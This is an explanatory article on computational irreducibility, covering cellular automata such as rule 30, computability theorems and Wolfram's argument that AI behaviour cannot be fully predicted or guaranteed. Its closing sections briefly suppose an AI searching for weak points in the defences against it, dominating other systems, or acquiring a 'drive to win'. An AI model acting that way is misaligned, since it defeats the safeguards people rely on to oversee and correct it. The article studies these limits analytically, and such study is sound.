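# Computational irreducibility and the limits on predicting AI behaviour

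## What computational irreducibility means

A process is computationally irreducible if there is no way to work out its later states with substantially less computation than it takes to run the process. Predicting its state after a million steps takes roughly a million steps of computation. The term comes from the physicist Stephen Wolfram, whose book *A New Kind of Science* (2002) contains his fullest account of it. Since 2023 he has also used the idea to argue that nobody can guarantee what an AI system will do.

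### Rule 30 and rule 90

Wolfram's standard examples are cellular automata. A cellular automaton is a row or grid of cells, and at every step one fixed rule gives each cell a new value based on its current value and those of its neighbours. In the simplest kind, the cells form a single row, each cell is white (0) or black (1), and its next colour depends on its own colour and those of its left and right neighbours. Three cells have eight possible colourings, and a rule assigns a 0 or a 1 to each, so there are 2⁸ = 256 such rules. Wolfram numbers these "elementary" rules by reading the eight outputs as a binary number. Rule 30 has the outputs 00011110, which is 30 in binary.

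| Left, centre, right | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Rule 90 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Rule 110 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Rule 30 also has a short formula: the new cell equals left XOR (centre OR right). OR gives 1 when at least one of its two inputs is 1, and XOR gives 1 when exactly one of them is. Suppose the first row is endless and white (0) except for one black cell (1). The black cell's next value is 0 XOR (1 OR 0) = 1. The cell to its left becomes 0 XOR (0 OR 1) = 1 and the cell to its right becomes 1 XOR (0 OR 0) = 1, so the next row is 111. In the row after that, the middle cell has three black cells above it and becomes 1 XOR (1 OR 1) = 0, which gives 11001. Two more steps complete the left-hand pattern here; the right-hand one is rule 90 from the same start.

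```
 Rule 30         Rule 90

    1               1
   111             101
  11001           10001
 1101111         1010101
110010001       100000001
```

The middle column of rule 30 begins 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 1 (MathWorld, *Rule 30*). The diagonals near the left edge of the pattern repeat with short periods, but the middle column shows no such order. Wolfram counted 500,768 black cells among its first million and found no repetition, and for years his company's program Mathematica used the column to generate random numbers. Nobody knows a formula for the colour of a given cell, and Wolfram has offered prizes for answers to three questions about the column. The obvious method is to fill in the rows one after another. Row *t* is 2*t* + 1 cells wide, so reaching row one million this way takes about a trillion cell updates.

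Rule 90 has a slightly simpler formula, left XOR right, and needs far less work. The XOR of two bits is 1 exactly when their sum is odd, so Rule 90 combines bits much as Pascal's triangle combines whole numbers, where each entry is the sum of the two above it. Wolfram Science's *Pascal's triangle and rule 90*, one of the notes to the book, gives the formula. The cell *x* places from the centre of row *t* is black when *t* + *x* is even and the binomial coefficient C(*t*, (*t* + *x*)/2) is odd; otherwise it is white. For row 4 the coefficients are 1, 4, 6, 4, 1. Only the two at the ends are odd, and there is a white cell between each pair, so the row is 100000001.

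We also don't have to calculate the enormous coefficients in row one million. C(*t*, *k*) is odd exactly when the binary form of *t* has a 1 in every position where the binary form of *k* has a 1. One million has twenty binary digits, so comparing two twenty-digit strings gives the colour of any cell in that row. The same note gives a formula for the number of black cells in row *t*, which is 2 raised to the number of 1s in the binary form of *t*. One million has seven 1s, so its row has 128 black cells.

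### The definition and its origin

A method like this, which finds a later state with much less work than simulating every step, is a shortcut, and a process that has one is computationally reducible. Wolfram points to a much older shortcut, the formula that gives the position of a single idealised planet orbiting a star on any date without tracing the motion in between. He regards most of the great successes of theoretical science as shortcuts of this sort. He defines an irreducible system as one whose behaviour nobody can predict without doing almost as much step-by-step computation as the system does.

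The "almost" allows for a faster computer. A machine that runs twice as fast halves the wait, but the work still grows in proportion to the number of steps. With a real shortcut, the work grows far more slowly. For the simplest automata, it grows only with the number of digits in the step count, so finding the result of a million steps takes about twenty operations instead of a million.

Irreducibility is also distinct from chaos. Forecasts of a chaotic system eventually fail because its starting state is not known exactly and small measurement errors grow. In rule 30, the rule and the starting row are both known exactly, and the only difficulty is computing what follows from them.

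Wolfram says in Wolfram Science's *History [of computational irreducibility]* that he had formulated the concept explicitly by 1984, after failing to find formulas for the cellular automata he was studying. Wolfram (1985) presented it to physicists in *Undecidability and Intractability in Theoretical Physics*, arguing that a computer is itself a physical system and can find the outcome of its own evolution only by going through it. Any physical system that can act as a computer should then resist shortcuts too. He also suggested that reducible systems "may well be the exception rather than the rule".

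### Universal systems

That early argument rests on universality. A Turing machine is a simple abstract computer that reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape according to a fixed table of rules. Some Turing machines are universal, meaning that they can carry out any other Turing machine's computation when given a description of that machine on the tape. More generally, a system is universal if it can perform any computation, given a suitable starting state. An ordinary computer with unlimited memory would be universal.

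Rule 110 does too, and its table is no more complicated than rule 30's. A cell becomes black if it or its right-hand neighbour is black, unless the cell and both its neighbours are black. Wolfram conjectured around 1985 that rule 110 is universal, and Matthew Cook, then an employee of his company, proved it in the 1990s. The rule's behaviour depends heavily on the starting row. Lawrence Gray, in *A Mathematician Looks at Wolfram's New Kind of Science* (2003), notes that from a single black cell, rule 110 behaves in a complicated way for 2,780 steps and then settles into a predictable pattern. Cook's proof instead uses starting rows designed to encode a program and its data.

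Wolfram argues that nothing can systematically outrun a universal system. If some predictor could, it would have to outrun itself, because the universal system can imitate any system, including that predictor. This argument is persuasive for some systems and some starting states. But if universality occurred only in elaborate constructions, few people would ever encounter it, as Wolfram conceded in 1985.

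### The Principle of Computational Equivalence

To get from a few special systems to most of nature, Wolfram needs a further claim, which he calls the Principle of Computational Equivalence. It is the hypothesis that almost all processes whose behaviour is not obviously simple are equally sophisticated as computations. With it, his argument runs as follows:

1. Whoever wants to predict a system in general must be able to outrun it, reaching its later states in fewer steps than the system takes.
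2. To do this systematically, the predictor must perform more sophisticated computations than the system does.
3. By the Principle, almost every system whose behaviour is not obviously simple already computes at the same level as the predictor, whether the predictor is a mathematician or a machine.
4. So for most complex behaviour there is no general shortcut.

Behaviour is "obviously simple" if it repeats or forms a nested pattern, such as the triangles within triangles that rule 90 produces from one black cell.

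Step 3 is an unproved hypothesis. Wolfram presents it partly as a law of nature and expects it to gain acceptance as examples accumulate. Step 2 is not rigorous either. If two systems are equally sophisticated because both are universal, they can compute the same things, but not necessarily at the same speed, and a shortcut is a matter of speed. Gray points out that some cellular automata can imitate every other automaton of the same dimension using only a fixed multiple of its time and space. He thinks it unlikely that rule 110 can do this, though he has no proof. If he is right, even universal systems differ in sophistication.

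Gray also complains that the book contains very little hard evidence for the Principle and leaves "obviously simple" more or less undefined. He calls Wolfram's belief that rule 30 is universal "sheer wishful thinking". His best example is rule 90. When it starts from a random row instead of a single cell, it produces a pattern that looks much like rule 30's, and Wolfram puts both rules in the same class of apparently random behaviour. Yet an explicit formula gives rule 90's pattern from any starting row, so a system can look complex and still have a shortcut. Wolfram accepts that such systems exist but strongly suspects that they are very rare.

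The most serious criticism of the Principle is that it provides for simple processes and universal ones, while computability theory contains problems that seem to belong to neither group. A class of yes-or-no questions is undecidable when no single program can answer all of them correctly. The best-known example is the halting problem, which asks whether a given program ever stops. In 1956 Richard Friedberg and Albert Muchnik independently constructed undecidable problems that are strictly easier than the halting problem, meaning that even someone who had all the answers to them could not use those answers to determine which programs halt. Logicians say that such a problem has intermediate degree. There are infinitely many intermediate degrees, and another lies between any two that are comparable.

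Wolfram replies in *Intermediate degrees* (Wolfram Science) that the result holds only for what one chooses to count as the system's output. The Friedberg–Muchnik construction has to simulate every possible program in turn to produce that output, so its inner workings contain many universal parts.

Klaus Sutner (2009), in *Computational Processes and Incompleteness*, made this reply testable. He defined a process as a very simple machine applied repeatedly to a string of symbols, and added an observer who may filter each string but has only a fixed amount of memory. He then examined a simplified version of the construction. It builds a set of intermediate degree and an auxiliary set, which together contain enough information to solve the halting problem. The same computation produces both sets, so even Sutner's weak observer can extract them. The construction, considered as a process, is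 therefore not intermediate.

That result supports Wolfram, but it covers only one construction. Sutner conjectures that the obstacle is general. He also acknowledges that his result depends on how much the machine may do in a single step, and that intermediate processes seem to return with stronger machines, though "for the wrong reasons". His earlier work supports the critics, because it showed that for every intermediate level there is a one-dimensional cellular automaton for which deciding whether one row ever leads to another has exactly that level of difficulty.

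Another defence is that all the known examples are contrived. The logician Martin Davis observed in 2003 that nobody had found an intermediate problem that anyone had studied for its own sake, and *On the necessity of complexity* (2012) argues that such artificial processes are unlikely to occur in nature. Since the Principle covers only "almost all" processes, a few contrived exceptions would not contradict it. However, Wolfram also expects that early attempts to state the Principle formally will oversimplify it and may therefore seem to contradict it, which makes it hard to say what would count as a refutation.

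The dispute over intermediate degrees matters fairly little for irreducibility. An intermediate process would still be undecidable, so no general method could predict its long-run behaviour. Gray's example of rule 90 is a bigger problem, because rule 90 does have a predictive shortcut.

### Pockets of reducibility

Even an irreducible process can have features that take little computation to predict. Wolfram calls these pockets of reducibility, and the repeating diagonals at the left edge of rule 30 are an example. Wolfram Science notes that in rule 110, one can skip ahead for a limited number of steps wherever a few localised structures are travelling far apart, since nothing complicated happens until they collide. A pattern with a short description is not necessarily a pocket of reducibility. Rule 30's whole pattern can be described by the rule and one black cell, but that description does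 not help anybody find the millionth row.

In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, the physicists Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld (2004) searched systematically for such features. Physicists seldom want every detail of a system; they may need the pressure of a gas, for example, but not the position of each molecule. Israeli and Goldenfeld therefore used coarse-graining, in which they replaced each block of *N* cells with a single cell and looked for a new rule that governs the blocks directly. For every possible set of three neighbouring blocks, they worked out what the middle block becomes after *N* steps. They then chose a way of merging the block patterns into fewer symbols, for example "black if all the cells are black, otherwise white". This works only if triples that look the same after merging always lead to results that look the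 same after merging. The coarse rule is then exact, meaning that running the original rule for *N* × *t* steps and then merging gives the same picture as merging first and running the coarse rule for *t* steps.

Rule 146, whose pattern looks random, is an example. With blocks of three and the "all black" merger, it turns into rule 128, under which a cell stays black only if it and both its neighbours are black, so black regions shrink from the edges at a constant rate. We can therefore calculate from a black region's width when it will vanish under rule 128, and the answer also holds for the wide black regions of rule 146. The description omits everything narrower than three cells, including nearly all of the random-looking texture.

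Israeli and Goldenfeld coarse-grained 240 of the 256 elementary rules. The 16 they could not coarse-grain were rules 30, 45, 106 and 154, together with their mirror images and colour-reversed versions.

The figure of 240 is weaker evidence against irreducibility than it seems, because many of those rules were simple to begin with and others coarse-grain only into rules as complicated as themselves. Whether the coarse rule is simpler depends on which kind of detail is discarded. A detail is irrelevant if blocks that differ only in that detail lead to the same future. Merging those blocks changes nothing later, and the coarse rule stays as complex as the original. *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems* (Israeli and Goldenfeld, 2006), a fuller account of the project, reports that 1,131 of rule 110's 4,096 twelve-cell block patterns can be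 dropped in this way. The resulting automaton is smaller but no easier to predict. Getting a simpler rule requires discarding relevant details, whose effects on the original system can spread without limit. The coarse rule still works because none of those effects show up at the coarse scale.

Among the elementary rules, they had only one example of a provably irreducible rule becoming reducible, and it is a weak one. The pattern 01010 can occur in the starting row of rule 110, but the rule never generates it. If that block is labelled black and every other block white, the coarse picture turns white after one step and stays white. This prediction is correct but gives almost no information about the rule's behaviour. Rule 146 is a much better example of what the method can do, but nobody has proved that it is irreducible.

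Investigators also cannot freely choose what a coarse description tracks, because only mergers that pass the consistency test yield a rule, and those may not track anything of interest. One useful case is rule 184, a toy model of one-lane traffic in which black cells are cars. Merging its cells in pairs by density gives an exact three-colour rule for empty road, flowing traffic and jams. Israeli and Goldenfeld found no valid merger for rule 30. They suspect that they only lacked computing power, since the number of possible mergers grows extremely fast with block size, and they argue that almost every cellular automaton has some coarse description at a large enough scale.

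## The halting problem, and how much of irreducibility is proved

Wolfram's case for irreducibility draws on much older theorems about what programs can determine about other programs, but these theorems are not enough to establish his claim.

### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

The halting problem asks whether a given program, run on a given input, ever stops. Running the program is only half a method. If it stops, we have the answer, but if it is still going after a billion steps, it might stop at the next one or never. Alan Turing's work of 1936 showed that no program can answer the question correctly in every case. The argument is short:

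1. Suppose a program H takes the text of any program *p* and any input *x*, always finishes, and returns "yes" if *p* stops on *x* and "no" if it doesn't.
2. Use H to build another program, D. Given the text of a program *p*, D runs H to find out whether *p* stops when its input is its own text. If H returns "yes", D goes into an endless loop. If H returns "no", D stops.
3. Run D on its own text. If H returns "yes" for this case, D loops forever, and if H returns "no", D stops. H is wrong either way, so it cannot exist.

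Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, extends this to other properties of what programs compute. No program can decide, for arbitrary programs, any non-trivial property of this kind, meaning one that some programs have and others don't. For example, if a program could reliably test whether any given program returns double its input, we could use it to find out whether *p* stops on *x*. We would write a new program that runs *p* on *x*, discards the result, and then doubles its own input. The new program doubles its input exactly when *p* stops on *x*, so the test would solve the halting problem. A similar argument works for every other non-trivial property.

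Both theorems rule out a single method that works for all programs, but they still allow proofs that a particular program halts or doubles its input. Rice's theorem also doesn't cover questions such as whether a program stops within a thousand steps, which we can answer by running it for that long. However, Zwirn and Delahaye (2011) point out in *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility* that for every formal system of proof, there is a Turing machine that never halts, but this can't be proved within the system.

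### Undecidable and irreducible are different things

Undecidability concerns whether a process will ever do something, such as halt, while irreducibility concerns how much computation it takes to find the process's state at step *t*. That state is always decidable, because running the process for *t* steps reveals it.

A process can be easy to predict at every step and still raise an undecidable question. Consider a search for whole numbers, positive or negative, that satisfy x³ + y³ + z³ = 42. The search checks all triples in a fixed order, one per step. We can find the result of step *t* without running the earlier steps, by working out which triple comes at that position and putting it into the equation. This is a shortcut because the work depends on the number of digits in *t*, not on *t* itself. But it does not tell us whether a solution will ever turn up. Andrew Booker and Andrew Sutherland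 found one in 2019, and its three numbers have seventeen digits each. In 1970 Yuri Matiyasevich completed a proof that no program can decide, for every polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients, whether it has a whole-number solution.

Conversely, a system's future can be decidable but impractical to compute. Suppose rule 30 runs on a ring of *n* cells instead of an endless row. There are only 2ⁿ possible rows, so the pattern must eventually repeat, and running it until then settles any question about its future. But Wolfram (2019), in *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes*, found that the repetition period from one black cell grows roughly like 2 to the power 0.63*n*. If that trend holds, a ring of 100 cells takes about nine billion billion steps to repeat. The future of any computer with a fixed amount of memory is likewise decidable in principle, but working it out may take too long.

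### The halting argument with a time limit

A version of Turing's argument applies to questions about what a program does within *t* steps. A program accepts an input if it stops and outputs "yes". Suppose a predictor takes any program *p*, any input *x* and any number *t*, and works out in far fewer than *t* steps whether *p* accepts *x* within *t* steps.

We can now build a program D whose input is a pair, the text of a program *p* and a number *t*. D runs the predictor to find out whether *p* accepts this same pair within *t* steps. D then outputs "no" if the prediction is "yes", and "yes" if the prediction is "no".

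Suppose D runs on its own text with *t* set to a million, and the predictor needs about a thousand steps to make its prediction. D finishes soon afterwards, well within the million steps. If the prediction was "yes", D outputs "no". If the prediction was "no", D accepts in time. The prediction is wrong either way, so no such predictor exists.

The contradiction does not arise if the predictor is slow. If it simulates *p* for *t* steps, D cannot finish within *t* steps, so the prediction "no" is correct. Simulation takes a little longer than the original run because the simulator has to keep looking up the rules of the program it is simulating. For Turing machines with several tapes, Zwirn and Delahaye give this overhead as a factor that grows only logarithmically with the running time.

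The time hierarchy theorem generalizes this result. It states that Turing machines can solve strictly more problems with more time, provided the extra time outweighs the simulation overhead. For example, there are problems that a machine can solve in about *n*² log² *n* steps on inputs of length *n* but no machine can solve in about *n*² steps. Zwirn and Delahaye use the theorem to show that nobody can speed up a universal Turing machine by more than a factor of about log² *n*. This is a rigorous version of Wolfram's claim that nothing can systematically outrun a universal system.

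The theorem is also narrow. It rules out a single shortcut that works for all programs, or equivalently for all inputs to a universal machine. It does not settle whether a particular program, such as rule 30 started from one black cell, has a shortcut. Rule 90 has one, which is compatible with the theorem. Nobody has proved that rule 30 is universal, and a proof would not settle whether it has a shortcut because, as Wolfram notes, we cannot infer from universality how long it takes to find a particular result from a particular starting row.

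### Zwirn and Delahaye's definition

To ask whether a particular process is irreducible, we need an exact definition of irreducibility. It has to be about programs that give the state at step *n* for every *n*, because the fastest program for any single result just prints it.

The usual informal definition calls a process irreducible if the only way to reach its *n*th state is to go through all the earlier ones. Zwirn and Delahaye found this too strict. Imagine a program that runs rule 30 but stores each row with one cell deliberately wrong, allows for the error at each step, and corrects it only in the last row. This program never goes through rule 30's real earlier rows, so rule 30 would be reducible by the informal definition, even though the program saves no work.

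They also considered a definition based only on time, under which a process is irreducible if no program is faster than the simulation. They rejected it because it left out the idea that a predictor has to follow roughly the same path as the process. Their final definition starts from the most efficient program that writes out every state in turn. Another program counts as an "approximation" of this simulation if it writes down, in order, pieces of data from which one fixed procedure can recover each state. Recovering a state must take far less time than the simulation spends on an average step. An automaton is irreducible if every program that computes its *n*th state, for all *n*, is such an approximation.

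Zwirn and Delahaye then proved that if an automaton is irreducible, no program can find its *n*th state substantially faster than the best simulation. By definition, any program that finds the *n*th state is an approximation, so we can insert the recovery procedure each time a new piece of data appears. This turns the program into a full simulation that takes hardly any longer. The new program can't be faster than the best simulation, so the original can't be substantially faster either. The same proof works for functions from whole numbers to whole numbers.

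All of this depends on the automaton being irreducible, and Zwirn and Delahaye did not show that any specific automaton or function is. They left that as an open problem and listed candidates, including rule 30, rule 110, the *n*th prime number and 2ⁿ written in decimal.

At least two of these candidates, 2ⁿ and the *n*th prime, are reducible. Writing out every power of two up to 2ⁿ takes on the order of *n*² digit operations, because the numbers grow to about 0.3*n* digits. Repeated squaring skips nearly all of these powers, as Wolfram notes for powers of three, and with fast multiplication it needs far fewer digit operations. Mathematicians also have methods for counting primes that find the *n*th prime without listing all the earlier ones.

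The definition also seems stricter than intended when the state is a whole row. The best simulation of rule 30 spends about *n* steps on row *n*, and recovering the row must take far less time than that, too little to rewrite it. A program that stored every row with black and white exchanged would therefore not count as an approximation. Rule 30 would be reducible by definition, although the program saves no time. Applying the definition to one cell per row, such as the middle cell, avoids this problem.

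### A census of small Turing machines

Proving that no program is faster is hard because there are infinitely many programs. If we allow only programs below a certain size, there are finitely many and we can examine them all. Wolfram reported a search of this kind in *P vs. NP and the Difficulty of Computation* in January 2026. Each of his Turing machines starts at the right-hand end of a binary number and stops when its head moves off that end. The digits left on the tape are the output.

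There are 4,096 such machines with two internal states and two colours (0 and 1). Together they compute 350 different functions, 189 of which have a value for every input. For eight of the 189, even the fastest of these machines needs on the order of 2*n*² steps for the hardest *n*-digit inputs. This is a true lower bound, but only among machines of this size.

A long computation does not prove irreducibility, so it is necessary to check whether another machine can get the same result faster. Machine 378, for example, can take 2ⁿ⁺² − 3 steps on an *n*-digit binary input, which is 509 steps for 127 (1111111 in binary). It works through a long series of patterns like a binary counter, then returns its input unchanged. Another machine of the same size returns the input unchanged in one step.

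The lower bounds can also disappear when larger machines are allowed. Wolfram compared some of his slow functions with what machines with one more state could do:

| Function computed by | Steps needed by that machine | With one more state |
|---|---|---|
| Machine 1511 (two states) | 2*n*² + 4*n* + 1 at worst | 2*n*² + 2*n* + 1 at worst |
| Machine 1342057 (three states) | exponential in *n* at worst | 7 at worst, for long inputs |
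| Machine 600720 (three states) | very irregular; 315,391 for input 34 | almost no gain |

An extra state lets a machine keep track of more of what it has read, which can save it many trips along the tape. Machine 1342057 changes its input by an amount that depends only on the last four binary digits, so a machine with better rules can stay near the right-hand end. A large enough machine could store the answers for any finite set of inputs instead of computing them. No finite machine can store the answers for all inputs, so it still makes sense to ask how quickly they can be computed.

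Wolfram expects that as machines get larger, more and more functions will allow no significant speed-up. He is extrapolating from machines with at most four states, and his results for the function of machine 600720 support this expectation, but those for machine 1342057 count against it.

The halting problem also complicated the census. One three-state machine, number 1955095, stops on every input up to 41 but runs forever on 42. Its motion on 42 repeats every 24 steps, which shows that it will never stop, but no general test works for all machines. Wolfram's count of 18,429 functions for three-state machines therefore depends on how many inputs he tried and how long he let each machine run.

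### The Rule 30 Prizes

Since nobody has proved that rule 30 is irreducible, Wolfram offered $10,000 in October 2019 for the answer to each of three questions about its middle column:

1. Does the column always remain non-periodic, or does it eventually start repeating?
2. Do black and white cells occur equally often on average, in the limit of infinitely many steps?
3. Does finding the *n*th cell take at least on the order of *n* steps of computation?

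All three were still open in October 2026, according to *Rule 30: One Black Cell*, a page on an independent website about the problems. Wolfram suspects the answer to each is yes.

Question 3 is the one about irreducibility. If the column did eventually repeat, finding a distant cell would be easy, so a yes to question 3 implies a yes to question 1. But even a yes to question 3 would leave room for a large saving. Running rule 30 directly takes about *n*² cell updates to reach the *n*th cell, and a method that needed only about *n* would be a million times faster for the millionth cell. (Wolfram's formal statement of the question is slightly stronger than his wording, because it also excludes methods whose cost is proportional to *n*.)

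None of the three questions can be undecidable in the way the halting problem is, because each has a single yes-or-no answer, and a program that just prints that answer is correct. Wolfram acknowledges, however, that the standard axioms of mathematics may be too weak to prove which answer is right.

Most of the progress has been on question 1. Wolfram's computations show no repetition in the first billion cells, and in the 1980s the mathematician Erica Jen proved that no two columns can both become periodic. Her proof relies on the fact that in rule 30, a cell's colour can be worked out from the two cells to its right and the cell below the nearer one. If two adjacent columns became periodic, every column further left would therefore repeat from the same row onwards. That is impossible, because distant columns stay white for a long time and then turn black in places when the pattern reaches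 them.

Condrey (2026), in *Finite Configurations Cannot Generate a Constant Trace in Rule 30*, proved that if rule 30 starts from any finite, non-empty set of black cells, no column ever becomes permanently white or permanently black. This rules out the simplest kind of repetition in a single column. For the middle cell to stay white forever, the starting row would need black cells at every second position endlessly far to the left. In rule 90, by contrast, the middle cell stays white forever if the starting row has one black cell on each side of the centre. Condrey's method does not extend to longer periods, and no one has yet ruled out even a column that alternates between black and white.

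On question 2, very close to half of the first billion cells are black (500,025,038). *Symmetric Nonlinear Cellular Automata as Algebraic References for Rule 30* (2026) notes that the odds are exactly even if the starting row is random. The middle cell's next colour is the XOR of its left neighbour with a value that depends only on the middle cell and its right neighbour. In a random row, the left neighbour is equally likely to be black or white, independently of those two cells, so the middle cell's next colour is too. Rule 30 also turns a random row into another random row, so the same reasoning holds at every step. It does not apply when the starting row has a single black cell, because that row is not random.

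For question 3, there is a lower bound only for finite automata, which are machines with a fixed number of states and no other memory. Such a machine could read the binary digits of *n* one at a time, starting with the last, and then give the colour of the *n*th cell. Rule 90 allows this sort of shortcut. *Diagonal Periods and Newton Supports of Rules 30, 86 and 135* (2026) shows, from the first 131,072 cells of rule 30's middle column, that any finite automaton that computes the column this way would need at least 8,191 states. The result doesn't rule out a larger automaton or a different kind of program.

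## Wolfram's argument that AI behaviour cannot be foreseen

Nobody has proved that even rule 30 is irreducible, but Wolfram takes it that most complex systems are, and he expects powerful AIs to be among them. Wolfram (2023), in *Will AIs Take All Our Jobs and End Human History—or Not?*, drew out the consequences a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. His central argument runs as follows:

1. An AI that makes full use of what computation can do will be irreducible, because by the Principle of Computational Equivalence it is as sophisticated as anything we could use to predict it.
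2. The only general way to find out what an irreducible system will do is to run it.
3. So nobody can write rules that guarantee such an AI will "never do anything bad". Some features of its behaviour may be predictable, but surprises will always be possible.
4. The only systematic way to rule out surprises is to build an AI that is not irreducible, which means giving up the full power of computation.

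Wolfram applies the same reasoning to an AI's surroundings. A simple controller may respond predictably to every input, but if its environment is computationally irreducible, nobody can foresee which inputs it will receive or what its responses will lead to.

The argument relies on the unproved Principle, and it also has a gap between steps 2 and 3. Irreducibility rules out a shortcut for predicting everything a system does, but a guarantee may concern only one property. Wolfram accepts that irreducible systems have pockets of reducibility, so he needs a separate reason to think that "never does anything bad" is not one of them. He says that any realistic, non-trivial definition of "crazy" behaviour would run into irreducibility, but he does not show this for any particular definition.

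### Instructions, tests and explanations

Wolfram considers several ways of controlling an AI and argues that none of them lets people foresee everything it will do. Developers can give the AI examples of good behaviour, but it then has to extrapolate from them, and nobody can tell beforehand whether a given set of examples will produce a system that can make a particular mistake. Developers can instead describe what they want in a precise formal language, for which he recommends his own company's Wolfram Language. People can read such a description, but they cannot work out everything that follows from it.

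Tests cover only the cases that somebody has tried. Wolfram imagines AIs running large parts of the world and asks how they would respond to a seismic event unlike any before it. Engineers could simulate only the kinds of earthquakes they think of, and he expects we would learn the answer only when the event happened. He adds that we have no proof that human leaders won't do anything crazy either, and history shows that they often have. He thinks people are more comfortable with human control because the leaders will also feel the effects of their mistakes.

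Looking inside the system may not help much either. Engineers usually find out why a machine did something by following its mechanism. In an irreducible process they could follow a few steps, but a full account would have to include all of them, and there may be no short explanation. In Rule 30, for example, the three cells above any cell determine its colour, but a complete explanation of the middle cell in row one million would have to include hundreds of billions of earlier cells.

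### The AI constitution

If AIs are going to make many of the world's decisions, people will need to agree on principles for them to follow. Wolfram calls these principles an AI constitution, a phrase he had already used in the title of an October 2016 essay. He imagines a text written mostly in computational language, with neural networks interpolating from examples where its terms are vague. AIs would then use this text to carry out a huge network of automatic contracts.

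Wolfram compares ethical principles to the axioms of mathematics. Gödel's incompleteness theorem says that if a program can list a consistent set of axioms strong enough for arithmetic, those axioms leave some statements neither proved nor refuted. Adding more axioms of this kind doesn't remove the problem. Wolfram concludes that a constitution will leave some ethical questions unanswered, and that in general nobody can determine whether its principles contradict one another. The theorem might not apply to a short list of simple prohibitions, but it would apply to a constitution written in a full programming language, because such a language can express arithmetic.

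Wolfram also expects any constitution, however carefully drafted, to have consequences that people did not foresee and will not like. Human legal systems handle such consequences with amendments and precedents. But if AIs run everything autonomously, he argues, people cannot make these repairs, because an outcome they regard as a bug may be what the constitution implies. A constitution that amended itself would not solve the problem, since nobody could predict whether the amendments would be right.

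This last part of the argument assumes that people hand over control and keep no power to change the rules. Irreducibility doesn't force them to do that. If a constitution will have unforeseen consequences, people have a good reason to keep the power to amend it.

### Weather, and a world of many AIs

Wolfram thinks living with AIs will resemble living with the weather. The atmosphere in effect performs computations, many of them irreducible, so forecasters can predict only some aspects of the weather. He expects AIs to produce their own equivalents of hurricanes and ice ages, and he suggests building civilisation so that such events don't fundamentally matter to it. But he notes that our senses and habits already exploit nature's predictable features, because our ancestors evolved alongside it for billions of years, whereas we have not yet found such features in AIs.

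The comparison also leaves out a difference that is important for safety, which is that an AI pursuing a goal might search for weak points in the defences against it, while a storm does not.

Wolfram is less worried that one AI will improve itself until it dominates everything else. He argues that no system can be best at everything, because for any achievement we specify, some other possible program exceeds it. For example, whatever limit we set on running time, some Turing machine runs longer and then stops. He therefore expects an "ecosystem" of AIs with no single winner.

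This is a weak reason for reassurance. A chess program can beat every opponent it meets without being the best possible program, and an AI could likewise dominate even though better programs exist in theory. Wolfram himself says that the ecosystem may be only the eventual outcome, and that the concentration of AI in a few systems carries some danger in the meantime. He also worries that AIs may pick up a "drive to win" from people, which a constitution could help to restrain. And if nobody can foresee what irreducible AIs will do, it is hard to see how he can foresee that a society of them will settle into a tolerable equilibrium.

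### Power against predictability

Wolfram's later remarks on controlling AI centre on the choice between power and predictability. In his October 2023 talk *How to Think Computationally about AI, the Universe and Everything*, he called this choice a "great societal dilemma". He argued that AIs that reach their full computational potential will be unpredictable, and that constraints that make them predictable will limit what they can do for us. He said that nearly every scheme for controlling the outcome faces the problem of irreducibility and also raises questions of political philosophy, since people must first decide what they want from AIs. In a 2024 interview with Reason, *Stephen Wolfram on the Powerful Unpredictability of AI*, he said that an AI constrained until we can predict everything it does "can't do very much".

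Many useful systems lie between the two extremes that Wolfram compares. When Mathematica used rule 30 to generate random numbers, nobody could predict the next digit without doing the computation, but everybody knew that the generator could do nothing except produce digits.

In *What Is ChatGPT Doing … and Why Does It Work?*, published in February, Wolfram (2023) had described a related trade-off between a system's capability and its trainability. Learning compresses data by finding regularities, and irreducibility limits what regularities there are to find. He therefore argued that the more a system uses its computational power, the less developers can shape it by training.

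In *Can AI Solve Science?* (2024), Wolfram trained a neural network with 59 layers and about 800,000 adjustable numbers to predict a cellular automaton. The network received 32 million examples of the automaton's patterns, each 64 cells wide, and learned to continue a pattern from its top half. It predicted the simple parts well. In the complicated parts it was often roughly right but got the details wrong, and its errors grew from row to row. More training helped, but he doubted that further training would help much more. Because he tested only one network on one automaton, the result illustrates his claim but does not establish it.

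The trade-off also depends on whether a network can repeat its steps. It may be impossible to train a network to predict a distant row of rule 30 without computing the rows before it, but the rule has only eight cases and is easy to learn. A network that learned those cases and applied them repeatedly would be both well trained and, if rule 30 is irreducible, irreducible too.

### One pass or many

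Wolfram qualifies his own argument when he discusses ChatGPT, which produces text in tokens (words or pieces of words). For each new token, the numbers representing the text so far pass once through the network, with no loops. The version he described in February 2023 had 175 billion weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and about 400 layers along its longest path. Irreducibility concerns how the work grows with the number of steps, but the number of layers in a single pass is fixed. Wolfram concludes that a single pass is "shallow" and cannot show irreducibility.

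For example, Wolfram trained a network of the same general type to produce balanced strings of brackets, in which every opening bracket has a matching closing one. After about ten million examples, it completed short runs of opening brackets correctly but failed on longer ones. An ordinary program can easily keep count with a loop, but he suggests that the network was too shallow to do so reliably.

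By Wolfram's own account, his central argument hardly applied to ChatGPT when he published it. A single-pass network may still be hard to control, because there may be far too many possible inputs to test and no simple explanation of what the network does.

The exception is the loop through the text, in which ChatGPT reads everything written so far, including its own earlier tokens, before it produces the next one. Wolfram suspected that such a system could in principle carry out any computation by writing out the successive states of a Turing machine's tape, but he thought that in practice ChatGPT did almost entirely shallow computation.

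Theorists have since confirmed his suspicion about what is possible in principle. ChatGPT's network is a transformer, a design in which each token can draw on information from all the earlier ones. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) notes that nearly all known results place transformers without intermediate text, called a chain of thought, inside a class of problems called TC⁰. Circuits can solve these problems with a number of layers that stays fixed as the input gets longer and a number of gates that grows only moderately. Transformers with a chain of thought can do more, and if its length is unlimited, they can simulate any Turing machine.

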